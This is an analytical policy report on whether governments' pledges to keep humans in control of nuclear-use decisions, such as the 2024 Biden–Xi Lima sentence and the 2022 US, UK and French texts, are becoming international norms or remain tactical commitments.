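# Political promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons: durable norms or tactical commitments

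## What has been promised about human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on the margins of a summit of Pacific economies. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to one sentence in the artificial intelligence (AI) paragraph of the White House's published account. The account also covers drug precursors, Taiwan, North Korean troops in Russia and trade.

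Since 2022, several nuclear-armed governments have publicly stated that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, in what this report calls human control pledges. The pledges respond to a worry that governments might be tempted to let software make more of the decisions, because armed forces are adopting AI to detect threats and plan responses, and nuclear forces have always had very short warning times. Each pledge is about a sentence long, and no government has attached a means of checking it, so how much the pledges are worth is an open question.

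The Lima document is a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Nobody signs a readout, and the other side does not have to agree to its wording. Each government writes one for its own audience and leaves out what does not suit it. In *Reading between the lines*, a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noticed that the Mandarin readout from Lima used "I" for some of Xi's remarks, which Chinese readouts do not usually do, and wondered whether officials had copied parts of it from the speech itself.

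The sentence appears in both the American and Chinese readouts, which makes it better evidence of what China accepted than if it appeared only in the American one. The English version of the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "stressed" where the American text uses "affirmed". The rest of the sentence, thirteen words, is identical, so the two sides almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand.

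The Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang filed from Lima for the state news agency Xinhua, also includes the clause. It reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which roughly means that humans should keep controlling the decision to use nuclear weapons. On its own, the Chinese could also mean upholding a decision that humans control nuclear use, but the ministry's English wording points to the first reading.

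China's readout omitted the White House's sentence on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which followed the nuclear sentence, and the American wording on AI risk and safety. Both appeared in a second text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson issued about three and a half hours later, according to the ministry's time stamps. The spokesperson also listed the nuclear sentence among the meeting's "common understandings", which is about as close to endorsing it as an unsigned summary allows.

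Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI, and it is linked to AI only by appearing in a paragraph on that subject. The only official Chinese version that makes the link explicit is Xinhua's two-sentence news brief *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which words the phrase as "human control, instead of AI".

### From warning to launch

"The decision to use nuclear weapons" is one moment in a longer process. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and pass on and carry out launch orders. Officials often add "communications" and shorten the whole to NC3. *The need for an international law informed code of conduct*, a legal paper on these systems, points out that each nuclear-armed state has built its own. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*,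 the Biden administration's statement of American nuclear policy, divides the work into five functions, from detecting and characterising an attack to directing the forces.

The process of launching nuclear weapons starts with warning, when satellites and radars pick up what may be missiles and officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Commanders and officials then confer with the leader and set out the options, and the leader decides. The order goes out in a form that crews can authenticate, and the crews launch.

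The person or body at the middle step differs by country. In the United States it is the president. France's 2025 strategic review, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), reserves nuclear use to the president alone. China's 2025 white paper on arms control, in the same collection, describes a highly centralised command in which units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces. On paper, humans already held the decision in both the United States and China when Biden and Xi met, so the Lima sentence did not require either country to change anything.

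The sentence also covers only that middle step. A warning system could use AI to sort real missile tracks from false ones, or a planning tool could rank the president's options, without contradicting it, provided a person made the final choice. This matters because the earlier steps can largely determine the later one. According to *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the way American forces operate means a president could have ten minutes between the first warning and the arrival of the missiles. The Pentagon, in its review, describes forces that can absorb a first strike and expects time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the administration some credit for that but objects that the ten-minute decision remains possible. A leader in that position has little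 chance to check the information the warning system supplies.

The best-known near miss in this field happened at the warning step, in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five intercontinental missiles rising from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly doubted the report. Vladimir Putin retold the story on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, according to *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК* (Telyashev, 2026) on the news site Vesti. Putin argued that a standard machine or algorithm would have taken the data as direct grounds for a retaliatory strike. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, so a promise covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the Lima wording, would not have required a human in his post.

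### The wider wording of 2022

Two earlier texts, issued by the United States and its allies in 2022, do cover that role. Both are broader than the sentence Biden and Xi later agreed to.

The first is a working paper for a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. In January 2022 the leaders of all five jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In July France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), in which they explained how they were carrying the January statement forward and called on Russia to recommit to it "in words and deeds". The seventh item in their list of risk-reduction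 measures is a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...".

They introduced this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account it was not new. But it was new for them to say it together, in a paper for an international conference, and partly to set themselves apart from Russia.

The Nuclear Posture Review followed in October. In a passage about accidental and unauthorised launch, the Pentagon wrote that in all cases the United States would keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. The American text also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which neither the joint paper nor the Lima sentence mentions.

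The key words are "informing and executing". Informing a decision means providing warning and advice, and executing it means giving the order and launching the weapons. The texts compare as follows at each step of a launch.

| Step | What happens | 2022 texts | Lima sentence, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors report; officers judge whether the attack is real | Human role in "critical" actions | Silent |
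| Advice | Officials confer with the leader and set out options | Human role in "critical" actions | Silent |
| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Human | Human |
| Order | The command goes out to the forces | Human role in "critical" actions | Silent |
| Launch | Crews carry it out | Human role in "critical" actions | Silent |

The weakest term in the 2022 texts is "critical", because none of the three governments said in these documents which actions count. Using software to filter radar returns before any officer sees them could be described as a convenience or as the most critical action of all. "Control and involvement" is also loose, since an officer who confirms whatever appears on a screen is involved but hardly in control. Still, a government that wanted to fully automate warning or launch would have to justify doing so under the 2022 texts, though not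 under the Lima sentence.

### Who has pledged and who has not

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and, since the Lima meeting, China. The United States has repeated its pledge. The Arms Control Association's country-by-country fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a May 2026 report in which the Trump administration kept the human "in the loop" in all cases.

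Russia has not made a similar promise. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, told reporters that Washington, London and Paris had all committed themselves and that "we would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, Reuters). China made one six months later. According to the Arms Control Association, the closest Russia has come is a December 2024 comment responding to a UN resolution on military AI, which called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. The comment is similar in spirit, but it covers military AI in general, and the lines the association quotes do not single out nuclear orders. Putin's remarks about Petrov do address human control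 of nuclear weapons, but they express admiration for a Soviet officer's judgement without promising anything about Russian procedure.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had no part in the working paper or the Lima meeting, and Dean did not address them. None of them belongs to the NPT's group of five, where the United States has tried to build support for the pledge. None has made a pledge comparable to those of the four states discussed above, although officials in Islamabad or New Delhi may have said something similar in speeches. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in control of them.

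### How the Lima sentence came about

The United States had wanted a broader agreement. In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Washington would try to establish a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He also renewed the attempt to bring China into arms control talks. When Biden and Xi met that November at Woodside, California, they agreed to work on AI safety and risk, but did not agree on any wording about nuclear weapons.

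For a few months in 2024, diplomacy on both nuclear weapons and AI seemed to be progressing. Torode reported that American and Chinese officials resumed discussions on nuclear weapons in January, though nobody expected formal negotiations soon. In February, China urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on no first use among themselves. On 26 April, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the first bilateral talks on AI. Dean's appeal to Beijing and Moscow came six days later. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," Dean said at that briefing, as quoted more fully in Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*.

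The AI talks took place in Geneva in mid-May and produced no public pledge. In July China suspended its arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse the document from a summit in Seoul on military AI. The United States meanwhile tightened its own rules. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions a prohibition in a national security memorandum of October 2024. It also mentions that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any sort for months. In Lima, China then made what MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) described as its first statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

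Reporters asked Sullivan that evening why Beijing had agreed, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). One raised China's refusal at Seoul and asked whether its stance had changed, but Sullivan would not speak for Chinese decision-making. When a reporter pressed him again, taking it as obvious that the two sides had negotiated the sentence in advance, Sullivan did not dispute this and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

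Sullivan said, in answer to a different question, that arms control is about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction is the wider family of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. This distinction may partly explain why China could agree to the Lima sentence while its arms control talks stayed suspended. The sentence does not limit numbers or deployments, and it was part of the two governments' dealings on AI. This explanation is an inference from the sequence of events; no Chinese official has confirmed it in these texts.

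Sullivan acknowledged that the agreement removed little danger, because he did not believe there was an "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The White House was concerned about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether the administration had any assurance that Donald Trump, due to take office in nine weeks, would continue the agreement.

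### Norm or tactic

That reply would have been strange if the two countries had signed a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after ratification. It remains binding when governments change, until a party withdraws or the treaty lapses. The Lima sentence is a political commitment, a promise between states that is not legally binding. The Nuclear Posture Review is weaker still, since it states one country's policy, which the next administration may rewrite.

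Some political commitments become norms even without legal force. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour that states feel obliged to follow and criticise others for breaking. Dean already used the word in May 2024, when only three allied governments had made the pledge, which sounds more like a hope than a description. Other promises are tactical commitments, which a government makes for a passing advantage and keeps only while the advantage lasts. A president in his last weeks wants a result from a summit. A rival wants a calm handover in Washington, or a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up. These motives would be enough to produce the Lima sentence but would not sustain it for long. Whether the pledge is a norm or a tactical commitment directly affects its credibility, that is, how much reason others have to expect that the states will keep it.

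If the pledge is becoming a norm, we should see governments repeat it even when they don't need a successful summit, and new leaders adopt it even when they dislike the predecessors who made it. The wording should become more exact over time, moving beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons towards warning and launch. Friends and rivals alike should press states that have said nothing to speak. States should also vote in line with their pledges, including on UN resolution 80/23, which deals with AI in nuclear command.

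If the commitment were tactical, governments would instead include the sentence when the two capitals needed good news about their relations and drop it when relations soured. They would keep it short, resist every attempt to specify what it requires of them, and say nothing when an ally stayed silent on the issue.

A third possibility is that leaders keep the nuclear decision in human hands because they have no wish to give it up, and would behave as they do now even if nobody had promised anything. Sullivan's own remark about the absence of imminent risk fits this view rather well. Humans would remain in control under all three accounts, so the fact that they have, as far as outsiders can tell, is poor evidence for any one of them. Useful evidence has to come from occasions when keeping the promise, or even repeating it, put a government at a disadvantage.

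## The case that the promises are becoming a norm

People who think the human control pledge is becoming a norm argue that governments sometimes come to feel bound by things they once merely said, and that this has happened before with nuclear weapons. Their argument does not require the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima to bind anyone now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, saw "growing international consensus" that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, and cited the Biden-Xi agreement as evidence.

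It is generous to read the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima as covering launch crews as well as the president, since the two leaders agreed on nothing about carrying out a launch. But generous readings may help a norm grow. If enough officers and officials believe the promise covers the crews, a government that automated the crews' work would have to justify doing so to them.

### How norms spread

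The best-known theory of how norms develop is in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes a life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges when a few committed people, known as norm entrepreneurs, persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. His group had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. This early stage depends on hard persuasion, and the entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from.

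In a cascade, states join quickly and with much less pressure at home. Governments that already hold the norm praise those that join and criticise those that do not. Leaders give way because they want to gain legitimacy, fit in with their peers or be well thought of. Women's suffrage is the paper's main example. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. By the time states have internalised a norm, people have stopped arguing about it, and officials follow it out of habit and professional training, hardly noticing that they do.

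Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. They offered this threshold as a tentative hypothesis, since they had no theory of why norms tip, and they noted that many never do. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. About sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 124 had signed the Ottawa treaty by that December. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting the ban between those dates. The ban spread even though the United States stayed out.

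Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made the human control pledge, which is above the one-third threshold. But this makes support look stronger than it is, because the threshold comes from campaigns among all the world's states, and in a group of nine a single government moves the share by eleven percentage points. Russia's absence matters more. A landmine ban does some good even if a large country ignores it, because fewer mines are laid. But one automated arsenal could start a nuclear war whatever the other eight governments had promised, so Russia is a critical state if any state is.

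No fifth nuclear-armed state has made a comparable pledge in the two years since Lima, whereas support for the landmine ban doubled in seven months. In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, the pledge is therefore still in the emergence stage, perhaps late in it.

American officials spent more than a year trying to get Beijing to make the statement, which suggests they suspected that China might not take human control for granted. This is a reason not to place the norm at the other end of the cycle, internalisation, even though no government argues that a machine should decide on nuclear use, as one would expect if the norm were internalised.

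The pledge also has its norm entrepreneurs. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of those talks with laying the groundwork for the Lima pledge. Brookings is praising its own programme, but its account fits the theory well because experts without power worked from a standing organisation until two leaders took up the idea.

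### A taboo without a treaty

Much of the appeal of the norm view comes from the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, which American leaders in the 1950s did not expect. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the use of nuclear weapons "would become accepted throughout the ...". Tannenwald (2005) set out in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* to explain why Radford was wrong.

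Tannenwald defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It consists of people's beliefs about using the weapons, not of non-use itself. It has never been legally binding on the nuclear powers. The United States and others consistently voted against UN resolutions calling nuclear use illegal, and Washington resisted the taboo for years because it wanted to be free to rely on the weapons.

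In Tannenwald's account, the taboo grew in four ways. A worldwide protest movement put pressure on governments, and its 1950 Stockholm petition collected 500 million signatures. Rivals used moral arguments against each other, as when the Soviet Union campaigned for a ban while building its own arsenal. Individual leaders also held back. Harry Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody, and Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran defence and foreign policy in the 1960s, privately found using nuclear weapons close to unthinkable. Finally, each crisis that passed without a nuclear explosion strengthened the expectation that the next one would too.

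Tannenwald's idea of rhetorical entrapment is the part of this history most useful for understanding the human control pledge. Both superpowers joined disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, but by taking part they spread the idea that nuclear weapons were illegitimate. Richard Nixon talked with Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but both knew that other people's beliefs constrained them, even if they did not share those beliefs. If this is right, the pledge Biden and Xi made at Lima could matter later even if they were not sincere.

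Unlike the taboo on using nuclear weapons, the pledge has no mass movement behind it, only experts, officials and some campaigners. A more serious difference is that a breach of the pledge can be harder to detect. The taboo protects what Tannenwald calls a bright line, and everyone would know within minutes if a government crossed it. If a government quietly let software take over an officer's job in a warning centre, outsiders might never find out, so they could not condemn it. In the pledge's favour, no nuclear-armed government has defended letting a machine decide to launch, whereas the taboo had to overcome open American resistance.

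Scholars also disagree about whether there is a taboo at all. Scott Sagan, whose objection Tannenwald discusses, prefers to speak of a "tradition of nonuse" that rests mostly on prudence, including worry about setting a precedent. If Sagan is right, the history is weak evidence for moral norms, because leaders were acting out of self-interest. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a more recent article, objects to dividing explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" ones, arguing that this hides distinct routes to restraint. Tannenwald (2021), in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, found that people in South Asia use the language of the taboo although the taboo itself is fragile there, and weak in Pakistan, so the language can spread much further than the restraint.

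### What a short statement can do

Governments can most simply give a statement force by repeating it, and China has kept talking about human control since Lima. In November 2025 it released a white paper that the Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some twenty years. In its passage on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control.

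On 11 March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said almost the same thing, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Fudan University reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, has also said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. China's readout of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 included the line "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan (2026) interprets as an echo of Lima in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

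These Chinese passages do repeat the principle, some of them without a summit to prompt them, but none names nuclear weapons. A promise about all relevant weapons presumably includes nuclear ones, so an optimist can say that the principle has widened, but it has also become vaguer. The government that makes the promise decides what "relevant" covers, as was true of "critical" in the Western texts of 2022. The military AI passage of Beijing's fullest nuclear policy paper in two decades would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence if Beijing thought of it as a rule in its own right.

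A public promise also gives critics something to quote. Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang condemned letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death. This is the moral rivalry that Tannenwald describes, and it suited Beijing. But Jiang's phrase about war decisions covers advice as well as the decisions themselves, which is more than the Lima sentence covers. If critics learn that Chinese software ranks launch options for Xi, they can quote the phrase against China.

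Campaigners can do the same to Washington. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told a gathering of Nobel laureates in Italy that the head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, had described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball warned that humans could lose effective control over nuclear decisions. An American official would find it hard to dismiss that warning as irrelevant, because the government has repeatedly said that human control is its policy.

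Officials can treat a leader's promise as permission to work on a subject. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, urged him to reaffirm human control and hand the question of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) had proposed that Trump and Xi bring in other nuclear powers and have their governments work out implementation and verification. A military planner could also cite the promise when arguing against a colleague who wants to remove a person from a warning system, and an American planner could cite the law in which Congress adopted the principle. It is not publicly known whether any planner has done so. The diplomatic record is less encouraging. CNAS noted that Trump and Xi had not discussed AI in depth when they met in South Korea in October 2025,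 and that no follow-on talks had taken place.

Finally, withdrawing the pledge would be embarrassing. A government would have to announce that it wanted the freedom to let a machine decide on nuclear war, and it is hard to imagine any leader doing so. But embarrassment is less of a barrier to abandoning the pledge quietly, because a government can stop repeating the pledge, or install a largely automatic system and describe it as human control.

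### What the Brookings authors propose

The most developed plan for turning the sentence into a firmer commitment came out of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in September 2026. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* has an American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese one, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes their proposals.

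Sisson proposes that both countries agree that only humans may initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would have minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack. The Lima sentence does not address this danger, because a human leader could still base the final decision on a disastrous misunderstanding.

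Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. The proposal would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use identical language to justify different amounts of automation.

Defining human control may be the hardest part. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that states already interpret the term very differently in talks on autonomous weapons, and that applying those ideas to nuclear systems is contentious. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the Brookings-Tsinghua experts decided to build two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that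 each side could see precisely what the other meant. That is sensible, but the two governments are still far from accepting a single definition.

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one side could tell the other that a strange operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne also quotes, doubts the value of the existing hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An AI incident might be over in minutes, before Chinese officials were ready to talk.

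Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them. But according to Lonergan, Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the White House's term. The channel resembles Jiang's hotline, though there is no evidence that the paper inspired it, and American officials had been proposing something similar. Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Finnemore and Sikkink thought such measures might build norms indirectly, because people who work together on technical tasks for long enough come to trust each other, but the US-China channel is far too new to test that.

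### Whether the words are cheap

The obvious objection is that most of this evidence is just more statements. If a statement is cheap talk, meaning that a government gives up nothing by making it and a dishonest government can make it as easily as an honest one, then repeating it ten times is cheap talk too.

Norm researchers look for evidence beyond the number of statements supporting a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink look for states justifying their conduct. When the United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would not have needed to explain. Criticism of breaches is another sign, especially when it is awkward for the critic. Tannenwald also looks at institutions and behaviour. For instance, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks, and Jimmy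 Carter shelved the neutron bomb amid public opposition, although it was hardly more inhumane than the warheads already in the arsenal.

By these standards, there is little evidence yet that the human control pledge is becoming a norm. No government has admitted to an exception, so none has offered an excuse for one. China has criticised the United States, a rival, over conventional operations, but none of the Chinese statements above is aimed at Russia, a partner that has made no pledge. AsiaOne reports that Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the Lima agreement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. That does not break the Lima promise, which covers little, but it does mean that the systems are changing faster than the rule. The same governments' votes at the UN are a further test of their conduct.

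Research on how norms weaken suggests watching which kind of dispute arises next. In the working paper *Things we lost in the fire*, later developed into a journal article of the same name (2018), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. When states argue about how a norm applies to a particular case, they leave the norm itself unquestioned. If they keep arguing about whether it is valid at all, the norm often weakens. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues supported this with case studies in *International Norm Disputes* (2023), and added that disputes about application are harmless only as long as they do not become permanent.

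An argument between the United States and China over whether AI may filter radar data would be a good sign for the pledge, since both would be treating human control as the standard. It would be a bad sign if the argument never ended because each side kept its own definition of human control. The clearest warning would be a government claiming that humans are too slow or unreliable to be left in charge of nuclear weapons.

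In the recent cases that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, states moved from disputing how a norm applied to disputing whether it was valid because they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. China already makes this kind of complaint in its white paper, about "discriminatory and exclusive rules" that blocs of countries draw up in emerging fields such as AI. China did negotiate the Lima sentence, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not help negotiate any version of the pledge. They would have some reason to treat it as a rule made by others if the four governments now tried to hold them to it.

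## The case that the promises are tactical

Sceptics of the human control pledge first argue that it was easy to make. A year before Lima, Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, predicted that any AI agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) quotes him saying that keeping AI away from nuclear weapons was an ideal candidate because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Wang meant this as encouragement, but if any government could agree to the pledge, agreeing to it reveals little about a government.

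Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly observed that governments have found the popular image of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon by itself "relatively easy to disavow", but have not formally committed to renouncing it. A sceptic would say that they want to keep the option to change their minds. The reason could also simply be that formal commitments are a lot of trouble.

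Two policy groups have given reasons to think the promises depend on political circumstances. CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) welcomed the American pledge of 2022 but warned that such commitments are "time and circumstance dependent". The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), published five days after the Lima meeting, judged that Donald Trump was as likely to hold back from an agreement, perhaps for negotiating purposes, as to continue with it.

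Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that unless states can keep the probability of an accidental launch below a set number, promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They mainly question whether the promises work, not whether they are sincere, since a government could keep its promise and still blunder into war because its officers trusted faulty software. Nearly a year after Lima, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the United States and China were both still opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. If either had mainly wanted to reassure the other, it could have said something about its own systems.

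None of these critics accuses Biden or Xi of lying. The tactical view requires only that both leaders would have been willing to make the promise whether or not they meant to keep it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Trager (2024) explains in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that when two states are bitter rivals, a threat that requires no sacrifice sometimes cannot change what the other side believes. This is the problem of cheap talk, and it applies to promises too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI, and they treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk.

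The usual remedy is a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending something now, as when a government mobilises troops. Or a leader can tie hands by creating a later penalty for not following through, typically by making a commitment in front of voters who will be angry if the leader abandons it. According to the political scientist Slantchev, actors bear the first kind of cost whatever happens and the second only if they break the threat or promise.

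In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon admitted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

An example with invented numbers shows why what a pledge requires of a state matters more than its wording. Suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that a state is sincere, meaning that it would keep humans in charge of nuclear use even if automation began to look attractive. If sincere and insincere states always make the pledge, the observer's estimate stays at 60% after the state makes it, because out of a hundred such states, all sixty sincere ones and all forty insincere ones would promise.

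Now suppose that breaking the pledge would harm a state enough to deter most of the insincere ones, so that only ten of the forty still promise. All sixty sincere states promise as before, so the estimate rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. In general, if *p* is the first estimate and *q* is the share of insincere states that promise, the new estimate is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The two cases differ only in *q*, and the wording of the promises could be the same in both.

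This calculation assumes that every sincere state promises, but some might refuse, perhaps because they resent a rival for asking. If only half of the sincere states promised, the estimate would be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

The penalty that an insincere state expects keeps *q* low, and that penalty depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose the goodwill from promising is worth 10 to such a state and the penalty for a known breach is 30. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the expected penalty is 15, so the state does better not to promise. If the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is only 3, so the state gains by promising. The second case is more realistic for a pledge about secret military systems.

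Sincerity can also change, which Patell and Guest call a type shift. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may come to want different things. If the state that the observer thinks 86% likely to be sincere has an even chance of getting a new leader, and the observer would put that leader's chance of being sincere at the original 60%, the estimate of sincerity after that point drops to about 73%, halfway between the two.

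### What the Lima sentence cost

Neither government gave up much by making the promise in Lima. They spent no money and moved no weapons, and official policy in both countries already left the decision to humans. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the two leaders had failed to agree on the subject in 2023, observed that Washington would not have had to "give up" anything, since it had already made the commitment on its own. China perhaps gave up a little more, because Washington had wanted the statement for over a year and China could no longer use it as a bargaining chip once Xi had agreed to it.

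A larger sunk cost might not have made the promises more credible. According to Patell and Guest, sunk costs are a poor way to prove restraint because a state that plans to cheat has even more reason than an honest one to keep its rivals calm, so it will accept the cost too. Their argument concerns a country about to gain overwhelming power through AI, which could benefit enormously from cheating. An automated launch system offers no such reward and might be a liability to its owner. But in both cases, a cost separates honest states from dishonest ones only if it falls on those that break the promise.

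The sceptics' case is less complete on tying hands, because both governments published the Lima sentence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists unilateral policy statements on AI and votes in multilateral bodies among the ways governments can tie their hands, and Patell and Guest give public commitments as the prototypical example. So the Lima sentence is not quite the private assurance that they dismiss as cheap talk.

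The Lima statement binds the two governments very loosely. The readouts do not define a breach, name anyone to judge one or attach a consequence. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two sides negotiated only the "timing and context of the announcement". Neither made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a strength, since each government had its own reasons for restraint, and they recommend Lima as a possible model for later understandings. A sceptic would see it as close to an admission that diplomats were bargaining only over when and where to make the statement.

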